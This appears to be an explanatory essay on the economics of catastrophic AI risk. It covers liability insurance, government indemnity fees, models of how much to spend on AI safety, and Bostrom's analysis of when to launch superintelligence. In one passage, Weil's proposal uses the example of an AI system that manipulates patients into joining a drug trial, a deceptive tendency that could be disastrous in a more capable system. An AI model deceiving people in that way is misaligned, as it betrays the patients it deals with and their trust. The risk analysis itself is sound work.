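The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operators of American nuclear plants share the cost of one another's accidents. Each site carries $500m of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to about $166m for each of its reactors, at most about $25m per reactor a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments total roughly $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. Congress has committed to considering compensation beyond that limit, but the Act doesn't guarantee any. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

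A $20 billion accident would exhaust both layers and leave about $3.7 billion that no one is obliged to pay. The operator responsible pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator, so a company with a single reactor would contribute about 1% of the fund. It would also lose its power station, which probably gives it a stronger reason to be careful than the Act does.

### Does a backstop make people careless?

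*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Let p(x) be the annual probability of an accident when a firm spends x a year on safety, D the damage, and A the most that the firm can pay. Society is best served if the firm minimises

x + p(x)D,

but a firm that looks only at its own costs minimises x + p(x)A. The gap between D and A is the *judgment-proof* problem, meaning that a court can't collect more than the firm and its insurers have.

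A government that covers damage above A can charge the firm for this cover. A flat fee does not affect safety spending, x, because the firm pays the same fee however much it spends. In the same way, a fixed risk does not affect a comparison between policies. A fee equal to the expected government payment, p(x)(D − A), brings the firm's total cost back to x + p(x)D.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion could halve the annual chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.1% to 0.05% by spending $30m a year. The expected damage would fall by $50m a year, so the spending is worthwhile for society. Whether it is worthwhile for the firm depends on the arrangement:

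| Arrangement | The firm's annual saving from the safety measure | Does it spend the $30m? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can pay for all the damage | $50m | Yes |
| It pays only up to $10 billion | $5m | No |
| It also pays a flat fee of $90m | $5m | No |
| It also pays a risk-priced fee, which falls from $90m to $45m | $50m | Yes |

The government used to indemnify commercial reactors for a flat fee based only on a plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that this gave operators no reason to take more care, except perhaps to design a smaller plant. The terrorism programme has a similar flaw, since an owner who hires guards pays the same rate of surcharge as one who doesn't. But private insurers and reinsurers would bear two-thirds of the Ashburn loss, so they still have good reason to ask about security.

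Guards also reduce the risk to their own building more than the risk to the country. If they lead an attacker to choose the office next door, they lower the building's risk without making the country safer. An insurer's discount for the guards would correctly reflect the owner's lower risk but overstate the benefit to society.

Insurers can encourage care by inspecting customers and setting conditions. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites cyber insurers, who charge firms with good security less and turn away those with poor security. It also describes owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs in response to higher premiums. The Alabama roof discounts are better evidence because researchers compared actual storm claims.

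Nuclear operators have a reason to watch each other, since each must help pay for the others' accidents. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate plants. The federal government also tightened its rules after the accident, so no one can tell from the industry's later safety record how much the shared liability contributed. The terrorism programme offers even less evidence, as it has never had to pay a claim.

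The right baseline for judging a backstop may be an informal government rescue, rather than a world in which firms bear their own losses. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or a critical industry. Without a formal scheme, firms would still expect a rescue and would pay nothing for it in advance. On that view, an explicit backstop can reduce moral hazard if its price depends on the risk.

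### A government insurer for AI developers

Trout proposes such a price for AI. Every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to buy indemnity from the government and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey. The survey would include developers because they know the most about their own models.

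The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 20% of the group to put a risk above one in 1,000, and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each person can expect to score highest by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

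Developers want low fees, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. One of Trout's remedies is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers as a group would still gain by agreeing to give low estimates, but each could hurt its competitors by giving high ones. This discourages collusion but rewards exaggeration, so the scheme relies on independent experts outnumbering the developers. The answers also can't be scored against the truth before a disaster happens, and a large group of honest experts may all be wrong in the same direction.

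Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A fee based on effective compute alone would encourage developers to train smaller models but, like the nuclear fee, would not immediately reward them for making a model of a given size safer. Trout also envisages individual fees for developers, which could reflect their safety work, but only from the next survey onwards if the scale stays fixed for a year.

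Revenue from the fees would help pay for safety research. Such research benefits every developer, so each would prefer the others to fund it. Trout suggests quadratic financing, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1m each, the project gets $16m, of which the government adds $12m, but if one developer gives $4m, the government adds nothing. The formula directs more government money to research that several developers want, though one developer could exploit it by posing as several.

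The fee and the research fund act on the part of the risk that developers can reduce. The indemnity covers any losses that still occur, as long as a government survives to pay them.

### Private insurance for AI

Moreira Tomei and colleagues would rely more on private insurers. A firm that uses AI carelessly would pay more for cover, accept conditions or go without. This treats ordinary losses, such as those from a system's bad advice, as losses developers and users can reduce. For losses across society, they suggest catastrophe bonds, which would pay for the damage but not reduce it. A bond may also pay the wrong amount if its trigger, such as the number of hours a service is down, doesn't match the actual losses.

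Shared models are a serious obstacle to insuring AI losses. If 10,000 firms build products on one company's model, a single fault can harm all of them on the same day, just as an earthquake can damage every house in a town. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also note that insurers find opaque systems hard to assess, and that courts haven't yet settled who is liable for many kinds of AI harm.

Cyber insurance indicates how large such a loss could be. The Federal Insurance Office modelled a ransomware worm that spreads through a widely used operating system. Across 61 insurers, modelled losses were zero at the 1-in-50-year level, $3.3 billion at the 1-in-100-year level and $49.2 billion, or nearly 12 times the insurers' annual cyber premiums, at the 1-in-1,000-year level. These return periods come from simulations of an event that has never happened on that scale, so they are much less reliable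 than the rates in an earthquake model.

Private insurers in 2026 are both selling cover for AI losses and moving to exclude them from ordinary policies. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that fail to perform as promised, and the start-up Armilla began offering liability cover with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. Since January 2026, optional wording from Verisk has let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applies to any use of AI. Businesses can therefore buy some protection against an unreliable chatbot, but they can't assume that an ordinary policy covers it.

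The terrorism programme would fill little of this gap. It covers only acts by people who intend to coerce the public or the government. A cyberattack in which terrorists used AI might therefore qualify, but an accident caused by an AI system would not, however much damage it did.

### Losses from events that nobody has listed

A risk-priced fee requires a list of possible disasters. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that for advanced AI the list itself is missing. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Their method tries to move events out of the last group before they happen:

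1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability of the event and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates when real events happen.
4. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the story and begins again with a new one.

The model for this is the Treasury's annual question to insurers. In 2024, the Treasury described a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner, quantities and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 people to it on the New York subway.

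If each type of catastrophe k has an annual rate λₖ and an average loss ξₖ, the expected annual loss from all types is the sum of λₖξₖ. Suppose that known events cost $2 billion a year on average. If underwriters then assign a newly imagined event a 0.5% annual chance and a $400 billion loss, the estimate doubles to $4 billion. An analyst who used only the historical record would have entered zero for the new event.

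The estimate depends on the 0.5% figure, for which underwriters have little evidence. The Treasury's exercise is easier because insurers mainly supply loss figures, and they know which buildings they cover. Overlapping stories are another problem, since including two versions of the same subway attack would count one risk twice. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to curb both pessimism and complacency, because a frightening story may look much less likely once someone writes out every step.

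*Dark Speculation* can help separate the elastic part of a risk from the rest, although it neither finances losses nor gives developers a reason to prevent them. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to identify points where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the disaster. If a developer controls one of those points, that part of the risk is elastic for the developer.

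### When nobody is left to compensate

Human extinction would leave no claimants, courts or government, so insurance can reduce that risk only through the incentives it creates beforehand. Trout accepts that governments are as judgment-proof as companies in such a catastrophe, and also describes the fee as a tax on the harm that developers may do to others.

Setting that tax is difficult. Martin and Pindyck's calculation values the lives of the US population at $3,000 trillion, which is implausibly high. At that value, a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would call for a tax of $3 billion, and a one-in-10,000 chance would call for $300 billion. The higher tax would amount to a ban. A tax that developers could afford would leave much of the risk unpriced, though it could still reward them for reducing it.

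In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for using the courts instead. He says a liability cap like Price-Anderson's makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, he would have the developer also pay punitive damages for the larger risk. One example is a system that manipulates patients into joining a drug trial, because the same tendency to deceive could be disastrous in a more capable system.

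Making developers pay damages for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, damages can cover a harm of $10 trillion. With ten near misses, they cover only $100 billion. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely each near miss was related to a catastrophe, and that developers might decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than safety research. Weil accepts that if near misses are likely to be rare, governments may need to approve advanced systems before release, as they do with drugs.

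## How much to spend on reducing AI extinction risk

A government can give developers incentives to be careful, and it can also fund safety work directly. How much it should spend on that work depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, and the size of the risk doesn't reliably indicate this.

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10m. Suppose that one threat has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and no policy can change that. A second, independent threat has a 1% chance, which a programme could halve. Spending to prevent the first threat is worth nothing. Ignoring the first threat, halving the second is worth 0.5% × $10m = $50,000 per person, or $17 trillion for 340 million Americans. The first threat lowers that by a tenth, to about $15 trillion, because there is a 10% chance that everyone dies anyway.

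### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had earlier asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Jones thinks the risk from AI is at least as large.

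In the model, a typical person gives up some consumption for T years, and at the end of that time AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses spending x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − R(x)) × βV.

Here y is income, u is the utility of consuming what is left after spending on risk reduction, R is the extinction risk, V is the value of the life that follows if nothing goes wrong, and β discounts V because that life comes later. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Jones starts from $10m per life, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption. He reduces this to $7.5m because a 40-year-old would have only about 30 years left when the risk arrives in ten years. Discounting then lowers the value to roughly 120 years of consumption.

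The risk function has a part that no spending removes. If R₀ is the risk with no spending and z is total spending in years of GDP, it amounts to

R = (1 − φ)R₀ + φR₀(1 − ξ)^z.

A share φ of the risk is elastic, meaning that spending can reduce it, and the rest is inelastic. The effectiveness ξ is the fraction of the elastic part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets the risk without spending, R₀, at 1% and both φ and ξ at 0.5. Spending a year's GDP then cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending can cut it below 0.5%.

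The inelastic part of the risk doesn't affect how much to spend, because it lowers expected utility by the same amount whatever the person spends. Only the product φR₀ matters, so optimal spending is the same for a 1% risk that is half removable as for a 5% risk that is one-tenth removable.

Jones's results, changing one assumption at a time, are:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining extinction risk |
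|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15m | 20.2% | 0.62% |
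| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best level of spending falls as the removable share of the risk falls, and is already zero when only 10% of the risk is removable. It is also zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 10% of the removable risk, or if the starting risk is 0.1%. But more effective spending can also lower the best amount. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk rather than 50% (ξ = 0.8 rather than 0.5), the best amount drops from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

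Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, drawing the starting risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100% and the effectiveness from 0% to 99%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the starting risk was drawn from a range of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

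### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These percentages look much too high, because the model appears to leave out most of the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. The resulting 0.33 percentage point reduction in risk is worth $33,000 per person at $10m per life. Jones himself values removing the whole 1% risk at only $100,000 per person.

The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, and the risk function includes the effect of ten years' spending. But the value of life is expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption, so the solution in effect weighs that value against the cost of only one year's spending. With all ten years of cost included, the same equations give optimal spending of zero for the baseline and for every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 4.9% of GDP. Most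 of the random runs would probably give zero too.

With the full cost included and the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk passes about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but the questions didn't limit the risk to the next ten years. His conclusion may well be right for someone who accepts the survey's estimates, but it doesn't follow from a 1% risk and the effectiveness he assumes.

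In slides from August 2025, Jones called a smaller budget of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending that much for ten years, or $1 trillion in total, breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points. His baseline function gives a reduction of only 0.012 percentage points, worth about $400 billion.

That function may be too pessimistic about small budgets. It implies that the first billion dollars is barely more productive than the hundredth, but a field that has received little money usually has some cheap, useful work left to do. If the first $100 billion reduced risk three times as much as the function implies, spending it would pass the cost-benefit test, but nobody has the data to tell whether it would be that effective.

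### Shulman and Thornley's government programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a simpler method. They apply the US government's ordinary cost-benefit test to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only American lives and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

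1. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. They put the cost of the package at less than $400 billion over ten years.
3. They assume that it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, to about 1.75%.
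4. With a world population below nine billion, a catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
5. At $7m per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley regard 0.5 points as a better estimate of the reduction. Their results, with one less favourable case added at the top, are:

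| Reduction in the decade's risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | $7m | 7% | $0.32 trillion | 0.8 |
| 0.1 points | $7m | 7% | $0.65 trillion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7m | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8m | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

With the cautious values for life and discounting, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.06 percentage points. The total risk of 1.85% isn't in the table and matters only for judging how believable a given reduction is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the total risk.

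The support for that reduction is weak. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match the available evidence about this one, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates a 0.1-percentage-point reduction. It may help people judge whether the number is plausible, but it adds no evidence that the package would work.

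The pandemic measures have better support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting their annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. The estimates of frequency and damage come from experience, but the size of the reduction is still a judgment.

AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Disease surveillance and other pandemic measures make up more than nine-tenths. The whole package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing, or fail even if that spending were extremely effective. On its own, the AI spending would break even if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. That is a small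 reduction, but whether $10 billion would achieve it is still a guess.

### The effectiveness figure

Jones's baseline function implies that spending $400 billion would lower extinction risk by about 0.005 percentage points. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the same amount would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, about 20 times as much. The estimates cover different risks, so they need not match. But a twentyfold difference could change the result of almost any cost-benefit test, and neither estimate is based on a measured effect of safety spending.

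For a rough lower bound, Jones assumed that spending 1% more would cut the extinction risk by at least 0.01% of its level. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned that number in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He also doubted that safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. If a safety measure works by delaying a product, its main cost may be the delay, which a budget for researchers would not include.

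Jones accepts much of this. In his August slides, he describes the basic calculation as incomplete until someone can say how effective mitigation is. In the paper, he varied the effectiveness across nearly its whole range, which shows how much the assumption matters but not which values are likely. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said he couldn't give the exact right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He still put it at 1% of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year.

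Ord objected to Shulman and Thornley's calculation, even though it uses his risk estimates. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, he called the assumed reduction educated guesswork and said that cost-benefit analysts usually frown on basing large spending decisions on such guesses. He added that a government should judge each part of the package separately. If half of the $400 billion bought four-fifths of the reduction, that half would be worth $517 billion and would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but the other half would cost $200 billion and be worth only $129 billion.

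One measure can also reduce the benefit of another. In an example from Shulman and Thornley's chapter, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other cuts it by only a further quarter of a point.

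Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should assess the parts of the package separately. He thought each measure might still pass a cost-benefit test under less cautious assumptions than those in the main calculation. He answered the charge of guesswork by saying that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is a fair answer to anyone who would set the benefit at zero for lack of data, but it doesn't show that the estimate is unbiased. People who have put together a package of safety measures may be inclined to overrate it.

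Ord also pointed out that the package would badly fail a cost-benefit test in Britain, which has a fifth of the American population and, by his estimate, values a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the benefit to Britain would be about 25 times smaller for the same cost. Thornley suggested that countries could share the bill, and Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

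Some calculations assume that mitigation eliminates the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk of AI catastrophe. They compare a world that faces the risk with one that pays for mitigation and is then certain to be safe, so their figure is the most that society should give up for complete safety. A government can't work out from that figure alone how much to spend on research that may remove only part of the risk, or none of it.

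*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* repeats Shulman and Thornley's method with the much lower risk estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. It still finds a case for high spending if there are sufficiently cost-effective ways to lower the risk.

### Research that makes a risk removable

In Jones's model, φ, the share of the risk that can be removed, is a constant. If φ is zero, the optimal amount to spend is zero. But φ depends partly on what people know how to do, so research can change it.

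Suppose that nothing available today can lower a 1% extinction risk, but a research programme has a 20% chance of finding a cheap way to halve it in time. The programme is worth 20% × 0.5% × $10m = $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for the United States. An analyst who treated the whole 1% as fixed would put the programme's value at zero.

Astronomers could track asteroids long before anyone had shown how to move one. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) guesses that NASA's planetary defence work has permanently halved the risk of a devastating strike on the United States, for about $3 billion. She calculates that this spending implies a value of only about $0.75m per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. Although the public broadly supports asteroid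 defence and the threat is well understood, the programme has received far less money than the standard calculation would justify. Chevalier expects AI to be harder, because other countries could benefit from American safety research without paying for it, or take more risks themselves.

A model with only one period also leaves out the value of starting early. Jones's function gives a dollar the same effect in the ninth year as in the first. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between developing more capable AI, doing safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. In this model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later hazard, so work done early protects more of the dangerous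 period.

In Gan's main scenario, the company moves computing power from customers to safety research. The amount moved is largest at the start, relative to what customers keep. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. In both cases, the extra research removes nearly half of the cumulative hazard over the period. Gan describes these as results of a scenario built on judgments about risk. The size of the reduction depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is, as it does for Jones and for Shulman and Thornley.

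Lashkari points out that information about the danger arrives over time, so a government could proceed without a reliable figure. It could fund a few billion dollars of research, see which methods work on current systems, and then revise its estimate of φ before committing a percentage of GDP. But a method that works on current systems may fail on more capable ones, and the government would have to make the larger decision before it could find out.

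## How long to delay superintelligence

Besides funding safety research, governments and companies could give researchers more time by delaying superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. But during the delay, people would stay exposed to other dangers that superintelligence might remove. The best delay may be thirty years or none at all, depending on which of those dangers the analyst counts as background risk.

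### State risk and transition risk

A *state risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in the same condition. Nuclear war is an example, since the risk over twenty years is about twice the risk over ten. A *transition risk* comes from making a change, and people face it once, however long they wait beforehand. Someone with heart disease faces a state risk every day before an operation and a transition risk during the operation.

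Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Damon Binder with a minimal model of this choice, published in 2021. Let h be the annual background hazard and p the launch risk, which is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone when someone launches it. A successful launch ends the background hazard for good. Until then, safety research lowers p at a constant rate k a year from its starting value p₀. The chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is

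exp(−ht) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−kt)).

Waiting a little longer costs h(1 − p) per year, because a background catastrophe may come before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains kp per year, because the launch becomes safer. Survival is highest when the two are equal:

h(1 − p) = kp, which gives p = h/(h + k).

The best policy is to wait until the launch risk is no higher than this threshold, then launch. The starting risk affects how long the wait is, but not the threshold.

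Suppose p₀ is 20% and k is 10%. If the background is human extinction from other causes, at 0.1% a year, the threshold is about 1% and the best delay is about 30 years. If the background is ordinary mortality, at about 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left to live, the threshold is 20%, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

| Delay | Launch risk | Chance that humanity survives (h = 0.1%) | Chance that a person now alive survives (h = 2.5%) |
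|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 92% | 72% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96% | 47% |
| 60 years | 0.05% | 94% | 22% |

The last two columns are based on the same assumptions about AI. They differ because humanity survives when one person dies of cancer, so that death counts only in the last column. We can't decide which column matters more by forecasting AI risk better.

A background hazard affects the best time to launch only if superintelligence would remove it. A hazard that would continue unchanged after the launch lowers the chance of surviving to any later date by the same proportion whenever the launch happens. Launch risk that research can't remove also affects the timing. If half of the 20% launch risk is of that kind, the best delay for humanity's survival falls from 30 years to about 24, because research has less risk to remove.

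### Bostrom's estimates for people now alive

Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

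His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. People have 40 years left on average. If everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. Nearly all of that tolerance comes from the assumed life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom has told critics that the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that.

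When delay is possible, his calculation resembles Binder's with ordinary mortality as the background. He maximises expected years of life, so the years that people live while waiting also count. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the rate at which research lowers the launch risk. The best launch risk is

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8.1 months, whereas Binder's rule gave no delay. Part of the difference comes from counting the years lived while waiting. The rest arises because a 10% fall over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 10.5%.

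*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among many others:

| Starting risk | Fall in risk per year | Best delay, no discounting | With a 3% discount rate | With a 3% rate and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None |
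| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years |

Without discounting, the longest delays come at moderate rates of safety progress, because waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and very fast research soon removes most of the risk.

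Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the centuries after a successful launch more than the value of the next few decades. A better life after launch shortens it, since waiting postpones the improvement. But however good life becomes, the threshold can't exceed the one in Binder's rule with the discount rate added to h. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, that limit is about 34%.

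In these models, a short delay usually means launching while the risk is still high. Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, which makes people more cautious. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is then 8.4 years, and the chance that the launch kills everyone is still 20.6%.

### The case for a late pause

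Safety research may progress unevenly. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers can build a system capable of superintelligence, and then a burst, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes that risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

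The first 1.3 years of a pause cut the launch risk by nearly half. For example, if the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until the system arrives in ten years, a pause of 1.3 years lowers the launch risk from about 30% to 16%. After that, the risk falls by only 5% a year, which is often too slow to justify more deaths and delay, so many of the best pauses in the model last exactly 1.3 years.

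If the decision-maker could also speed up development, the best choice in the same example would be to skip the ten years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom summarises this strategy of developing quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its current risk. The best policy is then to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the average launch forward by two years but slightly raises the risk.

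The case for pausing late depends on whether people can keep such a system safely under control while they study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that faces a hazard every month it runs its current system and a further hazard each time it advances to a stronger one. Slowing down prolongs the first hazard and leaves the total from the second unchanged, unless safety research during the extra time lowers both.

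Gan's scenario starts with judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power. A strict safety regime would cut that chance to 40%. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk to 40%. If research were half that productive, the same equation would give a risk of about 57%. If it achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%.

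An early pause adds little risk in this scenario because the first system is fairly safe. By the end of the 18 months, the hazard has reached 1.2 a month, and half of it comes from running the current system. By Gan's equations, a one-month pause at that point would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe, even if all the computing power freed from development went to safety research. A company could reduce this hazard by restricting access to the system, but Bostrom's main calculation leaves the hazard out and counts only ordinary mortality during the pause. If an unlaunched system is dangerous, the safest time to pause may be earlier.

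### Lowering mortality without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that ordinary mortality is a reason to launch superintelligence early only if nothing else can reduce it. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year delay as now die in ten years, and most people alive today could expect to survive the delay.

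His tables show how much the best pause depends on background mortality. With a starting risk of 80%, a system that is ready now, and progress that slows to 5% a year after the initial burst, the best pause is 6.3 years at today's mortality. If mortality fell to 1 in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Mortality would then be the same before and after the launch, so the remaining reason to launch would be better quality of life. If mortality doubled instead, perhaps because advanced AI had spread new weapons, the best pause would be 2.6 years.

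Bostrom doubts that less advanced AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most people. He finds a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. But even a partial success, such as halving mortality from 2.5% to 1.25% a year, would move the best delay from zero to about six years in the example with Binder's rule. Governments can also fund medical research. An analyst who treats mortality as fixed for every policy except superintelligence leaves out that alternative and favours an early launch.

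### Objections to Bostrom's analysis

Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in the paper and says that his results don't by themselves support any policy. He has also replied to critics that voters and governments give little weight to people who don't yet exist. That may be true, but it doesn't justify ignoring those people.

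Even moderate concern for future generations can change the result. In the table for Binder's rule, a ten-year delay lowers a living person's chance of survival by 8 percentage points and raises humanity's by 12. The delay is therefore better than an immediate launch for anyone who gives future generations more than about two-thirds as much weight as people alive now.

Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a life of 1,000 years. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Bostrom's more cautious model partly addresses the point about preferences, but its measure of caution comes from health economics,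 which has no data on lives of 1,400 years.

The gains and losses would also fall unevenly. With a starting risk of 50% and k at 10%, Binder's rule implies an immediate launch for someone with ten years left to live and a delay of more than 12 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

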